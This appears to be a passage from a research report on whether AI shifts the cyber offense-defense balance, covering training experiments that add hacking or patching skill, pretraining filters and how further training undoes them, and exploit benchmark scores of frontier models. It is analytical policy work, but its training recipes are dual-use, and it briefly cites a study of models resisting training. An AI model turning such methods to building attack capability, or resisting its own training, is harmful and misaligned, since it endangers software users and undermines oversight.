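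Mistaken beliefs about the balance can do damage. Jervis describes how European leaders before 1914 thought attack had the advantage, so they armed heavily and felt strong pressure to strike first once war seemed likely. During the war, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Most of the public cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected measure attack, so governments that rely on them could make a similar mistake about AI and invest in hacking when faster patching would protect them better.

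A partial improvement in defence may also help less than it seems to. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. This result comes from a model of two states deciding whether to attack, and cyber intrusions may not follow the same pattern.

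Jervis's theory fits governments and companies that mainly want to be safe, but not criminals, who would want hacking tools even if everyone else disarmed. Better ways of signalling peaceful intentions might therefore calm a race between states without much effect on ordinary cybercrime.

### Why more searching might help attackers first

Jervis argued that whether attack or defence has the advantage depends chiefly on technology and geography. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that it also depends on how much both sides invest. In their example, a wall that covers half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because an attacker can go through the gap. If both sides double their spending and this lets the defender finish the wall, the defender gains more than the attacker.

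Their model of software works in a similar way. An attacker wants a zero-day, a flaw that the defenders have not yet found. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. When the defenders have found nearly every flaw, few remain that only the attacker knows about.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds 100p flaws on average. The defender misses a share 1 − p of these, which leaves the attacker with 100p(1 − p) flaws.

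| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, also found by the defender | Known only to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | 1 |

When p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker's stock nearly triples, although the defender has improved just as much. A further rise to 0.9 brings the stock back to 9. Acceleration therefore favours attackers if it takes both sides from 0.1 to 0.5, and defenders if it takes them from 0.5 to 0.9. A supporter of rapid progress could add that moving faster shortens the dangerous period in between.

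The average number of flaws may make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker may need only one. At p = 0.99, the attacker holds one zero-day on average and has about a 63% chance of holding at least one. That chance falls to just under 10% only when both sides reach p = 0.999.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no new flaws appear during the period they model, but real software changes constantly. If each year's new code adds another 100 flaws, and each side finds 90% of them, the attacker gains nine more zero-days every year. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run only if they found most flaws and found them faster than programmers introduced new ones. AI could help defenders by making code more reliable, or hinder them by letting people produce far more of it.

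The worked example also assumes that both sides put in equal effort. If the attacker instead finds each flaw with probability q and the defender with probability p, the attacker's stock of zero-days is 100·q(1 − p). An attacker who finds half the flaws has 45 zero-days against a defender who finds 10% of them, but only 5 against one who finds 90%. Better discovery tools could therefore help the makers of a popular browser while harming a small firm with neglected software.

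Another assumption is that each side's discoveries are independent. Attackers and defenders who use the same AI model might find many of the same flaws. If the correlation between their discoveries is ρ, the attacker's stock becomes 100·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At p = 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 reduces it from 25 to 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might well overlap more than those found by human searchers, which would favour defenders and could offset the attackers' early gain. The best study they could cite suggested that attackers had rarely rediscovered the flaws defenders found, but it predates today's language models.

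Returns on effort are unlikely to be steady either. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model, the last flaw is no harder to find than the first. If each month of searching uncovers the same proportion of the remaining flaws, finding 99% of the flaws takes almost seven times as long as finding 50%. They found that the basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns, but reaching the later, safer stage takes more effort.

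The example's most important assumption is probably instant patching, which makes a flaw useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. If defenders instead repair only a share f of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them, the attacker's stock is 100·p(1 − fp). When f is one half, the stock rises from 37.5 at p = 0.5 to about 50 at p = 0.99, so defenders never get the later benefit. The stock starts to fall at high p only if f is greater than one half, and it falls close to zero only if defenders repair almost everything in time. Better discovery could therefore keep helping attackers for as long as repair remains slow.

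The pattern does not hold for every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected missile defence to keep favouring attackers as both sides add missiles, because a defender cannot cover the whole sky with interceptors. Software has a finite number of flaws at any one time, so a defender could conceivably find them all.

### Developing defences first

Even if a capability will inevitably arrive, governments and developers can try to influence what arrives before it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying biological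 weapons for as long as possible.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into an approach for governments, funders and companies. They considered three types of technology worth advancing early: safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful; defensive technologies, which reduce its harm without changing it; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. The approach works only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible.

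Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes a particularly clear example, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption, so engineers are trying to replace it before such machines exist. The new encryption counters the threat directly and does not help anyone build a quantum computer. Sandberg expects differential technology development to work best in cases like this. He thinks it is less likely to succeed with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mixed.

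Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related proposal in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". He wanted people to build technology quickly but to favour kinds that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines and more secure computer hardware. He also put great weight on decentralisation. He was wary of protections that depend on a powerful government or company deciding who is trustworthy, and preferred ones that people can use themselves.

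Neither proposal fits AI for vulnerability discovery well, because one general model can help both attackers and defenders, whereas a vaccine protects people without making a virus more dangerous. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except that they are an advantage if responsible countries make them and gain a lead. On that view, training a model like GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities does not count as differential development just because the company hopes that defenders will use it. Good intentions are also a poor guide to a technology's effects, as Sandberg illustrates by recalling that Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said it would make war impossible.

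Supporters can reply that defenders benefit from getting the same tool first. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose defenders use a new model alone, find half the flaws and patch them. Attackers then obtain the model, and each side independently finds half of the remaining 50. The attackers end up with 12.5 zero-days on average, compared with 25 if both sides had started together. They would have even fewer if their copy tended to miss the same flaws that the defenders' copy missed.

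Developers can create such a head start by restricting access, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. They can also give trusted defenders fuller help than the public gets. The benefit depends on how much patching defenders finish before attackers get similar abilities. It also goes mainly to the organisations the developer selects, so a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may get nothing until attackers have the tool too. Restricted access fits poorly with Buterin's version of the idea because a company has to decide who counts as a defender.

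A developer could reduce its dependence on access controls by training models for work that helps defence more than attack, such as writing correct patches or spotting intruders in computer records, the task in Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark. The case for patching is especially strong, because in the model of 100 flaws it determines whether better discovery ever starts to favour defenders. These skills are still partly dual use. An attacker could train against an intrusion detector to evade it, and a model that can repair a flaw already has some of the capability needed to exploit it.

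### What evidence could test the theories

Each theory makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson's arms race | A government or company invests more in hacking skill after a rival reveals progress | Investment follows customer demand and the cost of computing, whatever rivals announce |
| Jervis's security dilemma | Rivals react less to clearly defensive work, such as patching, than to vulnerability discovery | They react equally to both |
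| Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling | As tools improve, attacks using zero-days become more common and then rarer, with the fall starting in well-maintained software | Such attacks keep increasing even where defenders search thoroughly and patch quickly |
| Differential technology development | Software that defenders searched with early access suffers fewer attacks once attackers have similar models | It suffers as many attacks as comparable software outside the scheme |

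The predictions about rivalry will be the hardest to test, because companies rarely explain why they trained a model in a certain way and governments keep most hacking programmes secret. Researchers could much more easily measure how often attackers and defenders would find the same flaws. They could have two teams search the same code, first with the same model and then with different ones, and count the flaws that both teams find. The larger this overlap, the fewer flaws attackers could still find after defenders had searched the code and fixed what they found.

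## Training experiments: adding and removing dangerous skills

Some researchers have trained models on security tasks and measured how much the models improved. Others have removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data and measured how much this reduced its knowledge of the subject. Both kinds of experiment mostly use open models, which anyone can download and train further. Most of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

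### Practice on hacking challenges

In August 2025, researchers at Amazon and Monash University published two experiments with capture-the-flag challenges. In both, they collected step-by-step records of other models' successful attempts and trained Qwen3 to reproduce them. Qwen3 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the researchers used versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

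The first experiment, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used 6,188 write-ups in which human contestants explain their solutions. It had no working challenges to practise on, because organisers usually take them offline after a competition. One copy of the open model DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and typed commands. A second copy, which could see the write-up, played the computer, inventing plausible replies and occasionally adding a hint. This produced 9,464 records. The second experiment, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), rebuilt 658 real challenges from a teaching archive at Arizona State University. Two open models attempted them, and the team kept only attempts that captured the flag, at most two per challenge, which left 486 records.

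The team then tested the trained models on 323 challenges from three benchmarks, one each at high-school, university and professional level. The professional-level benchmark, Cybench, has 40 challenges.

| Qwen3 version | Test | Before training | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Cybench | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 8 billion | All three | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
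| 14 billion | Cybench | 12.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| 14 billion | All three | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 32 billion | All three | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

After training on CTF-Dojo, the largest model solved about 103 challenges, up from 71. It outperformed both of the models it had learned from, perhaps because those models had worked with hints from human write-ups. However, half of the 32 extra solutions were to high-school challenges, and only five were to Cybench challenges. The Cybench score of 17.5% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about six percentage points, so it would be weak evidence by itself. Scores rose at every model size and on every benchmark, which is much harder to explain by chance.

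CTF-Dojo used a small set of good data, with about a twentieth as many records as Cyber-Zero, and brought the largest model to within five challenges of its Cyber-Zero score. Scores mostly rose at all three model sizes as the team added records, except that the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with 100 records than with none. Neither experiment brought any model up to the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general commercial model from 2024, which solved 37.2% of the challenges.

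The team removed challenges that overlapped with the benchmarks, so the models had to solve new challenges, though these were of familiar types, such as breaking a code or taking apart a compiled program. The tests don't show whether the gains extend to attacks on ordinary software.

Perhaps any extra practice with a computer would have raised the scores. *Cyber-Zero* partly tests this by also training SWE-agent-LM, a set of models that other researchers had already trained to fix ordinary programming errors. Before security training, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for the Qwen model it was built from, so practice at programming had apparently made it worse at hacking. Security training then raised its score to 26.3%. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 0% to 16.7%, though some of that gain probably came from learning how to issue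 commands in the test rather than how to hack.

### From a benchmark's check to a training reward

Experiments in 2026 used larger models and flaws in real software. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. They turned public records of software flaws into tasks in which, as in earlier benchmarks such as CyberGym, the model must write an input that crashes the unpatched version of a program but not the patched one. They had another open model, GLM 5.2, attempt the tasks, then trained Qwen on its successful attempts.

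On CyberGym itself, with an hour for each task, the trained model solved 58.1% of tasks, up from 29.6% before training and above GLM 5.2's 43.3%. The gain is larger than in the capture-the-flag studies and comes from a much bigger model, so targeted training doesn't only work on small models.

Some features of the experiment may have inflated the result. The training tasks and CyberGym both consist of known flaws in publicly available software, and Yang and colleagues report no check for overlap in their main text. The trained model's score also ranged from 45.6% to 58.1% depending on how the surrounding software condensed the record of a long attempt, and the headline figure is the highest of these scores. Every model in the comparison had the same tools, but only the trained one had learned from examples made with the setup behind that figure.

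Yang and colleagues describe their model, OpenAegis, as defensive. Its training included writing patches and answering security questions, but they tested only its ability to make programs crash. They leave a proper evaluation of patching to future work. The experiment is good evidence that work presented as defensive can improve a skill attackers want, but it doesn't show how much the training helps with patching.

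It is harder to judge how much time such training saves. Kimi K2.7, a larger general-purpose model, solved 51.7% of CyberGym without CyberFactory. If ordinary progress would soon have brought Qwen to the same level, the training might have saved only months. That reasoning depends on general-purpose models getting no targeted training of their own, but at least one of them does get it.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning of two general models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the tasks, or about a thousand attempts in each round of training. The tasks resembled CyberGym's, and Xiaomi considered using CyberGym's check as the reward. It found that the check could reject a correct answer if the official patch was incomplete, and that unrelated changes between the unpatched and patched versions could also affect the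 result. Xiaomi's replacement compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report. Xiaomi wanted the check to be accurate, consistent and cheap because it "doubles as the RL reward".

This is a documented case of a developer turning a benchmark into training material. CyberGym's designers built it to measure what AI systems can do in cybersecurity, and Xiaomi adapted the task and repaired the check to train a model. Xiaomi calls the skill foundational to developing exploits. But CyberGym supplied mainly the format. The tens of thousands of confirmed flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has tested open-source programs since 2016 so that maintainers can fix the flaws it finds. A developer could have built similar tasks from that archive without CyberGym, though perhaps somewhat later.

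Xiaomi reports that its models' security scores rose during the run. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the security tasks, because 68% of the tasks were programming and others were design and office work. A second run without the security tasks would show their effect, but the larger model's reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million, which may explain why developers seldom publish such comparisons.

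Smaller groups can also do this kind of training. Li, W and colleagues (2026) report in *Feyospace-v1* that a laboratory of seven people produced 164,269 training records. The three models it trained improved by an average of about 24% on CyberGym and 10% on capture-the-flag benchmarks. Zhuo and colleagues had already acknowledged in the CTF-Dojo paper that their approach lowered the technical barrier to training capable hacking agents.

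### Training models to repair flaws

Patching is a natural skill to train if developers want to help defenders more than attackers. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CyberForge*, a project involving the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had AI agents insert flaws into real open-source programs, checked that each flaw could be triggered, and ended up with 1,034 usable flaws. They then trained three versions of Google's open model Gemma 4 on successful repairs.

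The main test was SEC-bench, which includes 150 real flaws to patch. After learning from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the version with 31 billion parameters repaired 72.7% of them, up from 58.0%. It reached 64.7% by learning from its own successful repairs, so the gain did not depend entirely on a stronger teacher. The 12-billion version improved from 8.7% to as much as 16.7%. Lbath and colleagues had designed their training tasks to match SEC-bench, which favours the trained models. They therefore added a second benchmark in Go, JavaScript and Python, since all the training programs were in C or C++. The largest version improved only from 12.2% to 14.8% there, but the 12-billion version more than tripled its score, from 3.9% to 12.8%.

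The analysis also shows that the 12-billion-parameter version mostly learned to check its repairs, which is useful in any programming job. Before training, it made an edit and then tested it for only 21% of the flaws. Afterwards it did so for 83%, but its success rate on the flaws where it tested its work hardly changed. The largest version already checked its work, and its gain came from getting more repairs right. OpenAegis used a memory-error detector more than ten times as often as the original Qwen model did. Some of the measured gain in security skill may therefore come from models learning to use knowledge they already had.

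Lbath and colleagues accept that training on their data improves a model's security capabilities, but they measured only its ability to repair flaws. To find out how much attacking skill a model gains as it learns repair, researchers could train one copy to repair flaws and another to trigger the same flaws, then test both copies on both tasks. The CyberForge flaws would suit this experiment because each comes with an input that triggers it. If the first copy improved much more at repair than at attack, developers could favour defenders by training models on repair.

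Terry Yue Zhuo, first author of both Amazon papers, thinks defenders need the attacking skill as well. He and three colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that defenders can patch flaws sooner if agents find them on their own. They expect hacking agents to progress from ready-made tools to dedicated training anyway, because the results of an attack are easy to measure.

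### Removing dangerous biology

Research on removing skills has focused on knowledge, especially in biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for knowledge useful in weapons or attacks. It was created partly because existing tests were private and narrow, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can resist training. The paper that introduced the benchmark also presented a method of unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The method lowered scores on the benchmark's questions while largely preserving general ability.

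The knowledge was easy to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for making open models resistant to tampering and concluded that at most a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo them. They therefore tried filtering out dangerous text before pretraining.

To build their filters, the researchers compiled a list of warning terms from documents that the WMDP benchmark's creators had released. The stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to be checked again. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power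 used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The one trained on unfiltered text answered about half of the benchmark's biology questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant biology, over ten times what earlier methods could withstand. Those tokens are only about 0.05% of the amount of text used in the original training, so a well-funded attacker could train them on considerably more.

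A more basic weakness of filtering was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone included that information with the question, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tested held up when someone both trained the model further and gave it documents containing the information.

Anthropic found a smaller effect with a more selective filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points and the filtered one by 5.8. The filtered model was not significantly worse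 on general knowledge, programming or prose, although more aggressive filtering began to damage performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model knew little of the dangerous material, so we can learn little from the experiment about how filtering would affect a more capable model.

Chen and colleagues also found that test results can be a poor guide to choosing a filter. When they added the classifier that performed best on artificial test documents to their filter, the resulting model answered slightly more of the weapons questions than an unfiltered one. They left open how much of the removed knowledge later training would restore.

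### Does filtering hold up in larger models?

The best available evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, even though a larger model can learn more from the few passages a filter misses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. The effect grew with model size, and their largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered ones to reach the same level in medicine.

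That comes close to measuring a slowdown in capabilities. If a developer's computing budget grew tenfold every two years, making up a factor of 7,000 in computing would take almost eight years. However, the delay applies only to developers that filter, and it lasts only if nobody later trains the model on the missing material. Many developers may not filter for dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future versions.

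Results for medical knowledge may also not apply to weapons knowledge. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that pushes a model away from medical knowledge, to make that knowledge harder to restore. The method withstood later training better when the researchers applied it to whole documents than to single tokens, possibly because their token labels contained errors. Their largest model had about a billion parameters, and they warn that the trends may not extend to larger models or to hazardous skills.

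Developers of biological models can more easily define which training data to exclude. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. They could do this by species, without judging what a passage of text might teach. But anyone can download the model and train it on the missing sequences, so a fair test has to include such training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) set up such a test, covering how well the model then handles viral sequences and predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of disease.

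*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to protein models, measuring how much later training a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one of the same size. The result can still depend on which sequences are used for testing. Of the 1,461 sequences from human viruses in one test, 926 came from the family that includes HIV. The researchers repeated their measurements without that family because the results for human viruses might otherwise have mostly reflected that one group.

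### Could developers filter out hacking skill?

None of these filtering experiments tried to remove hacking skill. Finding the relevant text would probably not be the main obstacle. *RedSage* (2026) describes a classifier that picks out cybersecurity text from the web, which its developers used to train a security model on more of that text. The classifier is closely related to the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and another developer could use it to filter out the same text.

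The harder problem is that removing dangerous knowledge could also remove useful knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tested a method that marks hazardous passages in training instead of deleting them. In biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. In computer security, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents on security, because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind and the model otherwise tended to refuse too much. *SecureVibe* (2026) found a similar link between security and general programming, as training a model to write secure code also improved its programming overall. A model that had never read about security flaws might well write code with more of them.

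Attackers may also need less stored knowledge in computing than in biology, because a model that attacks a program can often read its code, run it and look up how its components work. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models in biology could still use whatever information they received, and that weakness would therefore matter more in computing. A filter for security text also wouldn't remove the habit of testing one's work, which accounted for most of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's improvement at repair.

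Still, hacking and programming are different skills. SWE-agent-LM improved at fixing software while its score on hacking challenges fell, so developers may be able to weaken a model's hacking ability without destroying its programming ability, as Anthropic has attempted with Opus 4.7. To tell whether a filter had worked, developers would need practical tests such as Cybench. The security questions in WMDP measure what a model knows about attacks, and a model could fail them and still break into a system by trial and error.

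Later training could undo the effect of any such filter. CTF-Dojo raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by ten points with 486 records. But Qwen's pretraining data presumably included a good deal about security, and the records may mainly have taught it to apply that material. A filtered model would have to learn the basics as well. In biology, restoring the missing knowledge took far more training for this reason, and a similar experiment in computer security would show whether the same is true of hacking.

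## Comparisons of released models with and without cyber training

Developers of the best commercial models rarely publish controlled training experiments, but they do publish scores on hacking tests and, for a few models, disclose whether they trained for cyber tasks. Comparing those models gives a rough idea of how much targeted training adds beyond general progress. Some of the largest gains have come in models that, according to their developers, had no such training.

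### Two models with security training

Anthropic regarded the hacking skills of its earlier models as by-products of making them more useful in general. In 2025 it decided to work on defensive skills directly rather than rely on general progress to give defenders better tools. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and probe simulated versions of live systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploits and malware.

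On Cybench, a professional-level capture-the-flag benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of 37 challenges when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. It was more likely to solve a challenge in one attempt than Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, was in ten. Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test the ability to break into systems, so Sonnet 4.5 scored far higher than the earlier models on a test of attack, even though its developers had concentrated on defensive tasks.

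It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the team's work. Sonnet 4.5 also benefited from more than half a year of general progress since Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4 released in between. Scores for a version of Sonnet 4.5 without the security work would separate the two effects, but Anthropic's post doesn't include any.

Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. On CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws in real software, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws with a limit of $2 per flaw. With thirty attempts, which cost about $45 per flaw, it reproduced 66.7%. Anthropic found that models several generations older also did impressively when it ran the tests many times. A larger budget for one model can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models.

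OpenAI published a security score and several general scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had vulnerability training. In the launch figures, the model scored about ten points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges, while the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming in real software projects, hardly changed. These two results suggest that vulnerability training improved a security skill without improving general programming, though the other scores make this less clear.

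| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Breaking into prepared systems | 67.4% | 77.6% | 31% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming in real projects | 56.4% | 56.8% | 1% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 76.0% | 81.4% | 23% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Operating a computer by typed commands | 64.0% | 77.3% | 37% |
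| OSWorld-Verified | Everyday tasks on a visual desktop | 38.2% | 64.7% | 43% |

Terminal-Bench is probably the most relevant general test, because models attempt capture-the-flag challenges by typing commands. Failures fell by more on Terminal-Bench than on the security test. General improvement could therefore explain the whole security gain if Terminal-Bench is the baseline, but almost none of it if SWE-Bench Pro is. The vulnerability training may also have had benefits that the security test didn't measure, since capture-the-flag challenges seldom require searching a large program for an unknown flaw. OpenAI's system card leaves some doubt about whether capture-the-flag performance improved at all.

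### What "not trained" means

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at patching.

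Anthropic used slightly different words for Opus 5, a cheaper model that it released in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that the company did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvement. Anthropic said the same about Sonnet 5, a smaller model. This wording is about the training tasks, whereas the statement about Mythos Preview is about the resulting capabilities. A company could include some security exercises in a model's training and still truthfully say that it never set out to create an expert exploit developer.

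No such statement exists for other models. The descriptions of training in Anthropic's *System Cards* for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 (both 2026) do not say whether it included security tasks. Both describe a mix of public information from the internet, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by further training to make the model a good assistant. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos 5's training data, methods or size. Nobody outside the company can therefore say confidently whether Mythos 5 had cyber training.

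Even the clearest denials of cyber training don't rule out some security training. Programming exercises often include faults that are also security flaws, and a developer may not count practice at fixing them as cyber training. General-purpose models may also practise on security tasks, as Xiaomi's did. Opus 5's training data included text generated by other models. If some of those models had security training, Opus 5 may have acquired part of their skill without anyone deciding to teach it.

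### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Two of Anthropic's tests help to separate discovery from exploitation. Anthropic named one OSS-Fuzz, after the Google service that supplies its targets. It gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, all fully patched, with no clue about where a flaw might be. The model scores 0.2 if it makes the program crash through a memory error, and more if it gains some control over what the program writes and where. It scores 1.0 only if it can redirect the program to run instructions of the model's choice. The share of targets with any score mainly measures discovery, while the number of top scores reflects exploitation.

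The other test gives the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147, which Mozilla has since patched. The model must pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It earns half marks for controlling a register, a small store for values the processor is working on, and full marks for a working exploit. Each model gets 250 trials. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain such an attack, so a full score does not mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

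Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 adds results from September. The table also includes ExploitBench, which grades progress towards control of Chrome's V8 component in 16 steps. Anthropic ran all these tests with its safeguards off, so the scores measure the models' skill and not what the public could get from them.

| Model | Cyber training, by Anthropic's account | OSS-Fuzz: any success | Firefox: half marks or better | Firefox: full exploit | ExploitBench: average steps |
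|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Not explicitly trained | 76.7% | 86.8% | 70.8% | 9.9 |
| Opus 4.8, May | Not mentioned | 38.5% or 61.5% | 68.8% | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| Mythos 5, June | Not mentioned | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 10.8 |
| Opus 5, July | Not deliberately trained | 79.4% | 87.2% | 52.4% | 10.1 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Not mentioned | 78.7% | 98.0% or more | 98.0% | 12.6 |

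Anthropic reports two different success rates for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz, 38.5% in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and 61.5% in the cards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody probably confused successes with failures. The higher one is more likely to be right, because Anthropic ranked Sonnet 5 slightly below Opus 4.8 on this test, and Sonnet 5 succeeded on 54.5% of targets. If the higher figure is right, discovery improved by about 18 percentage points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, rather than 41.

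Exploitation improved much more over the same two months. Opus 4.8 produced 22 full Firefox exploits in 250 trials and Opus 5 produced 131. In 410 runs on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. If Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 is accurate, a general upgrade greatly increased a dangerous skill that no one was trying to improve.

The models differ most at the last stage of building an exploit. Among the Firefox trials in which each model got at least half marks, Opus 4.8 finished the exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60%, Mythos Preview in 82% and Mythos 5 in 98%. Anthropic treats half marks on this test as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. That reading is questionable because the model receives the crashes at the start and half marks already require some exploitation. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence for the same conclusion.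 Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws in almost the same share of targets, but Opus 5 earned the top score on 4 targets and Mythos 5 on 13.

An earlier comparison also showed a much larger gain in exploitation than in discovery. Discovery roughly doubled when Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on a larger version of OSS-Fuzz with roughly 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. On the Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment.

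### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much smaller gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must cross step by step to reach a goal such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. These networks contain common weaknesses, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Anthropic reprinted the institute's findings on an early version of Opus 5.

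On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 had done so in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Doing Life is a similar network with some basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed the whole attack there. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although the Mythos models completed more steps on average.

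The remaining range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not finish but got further on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they had a way in.

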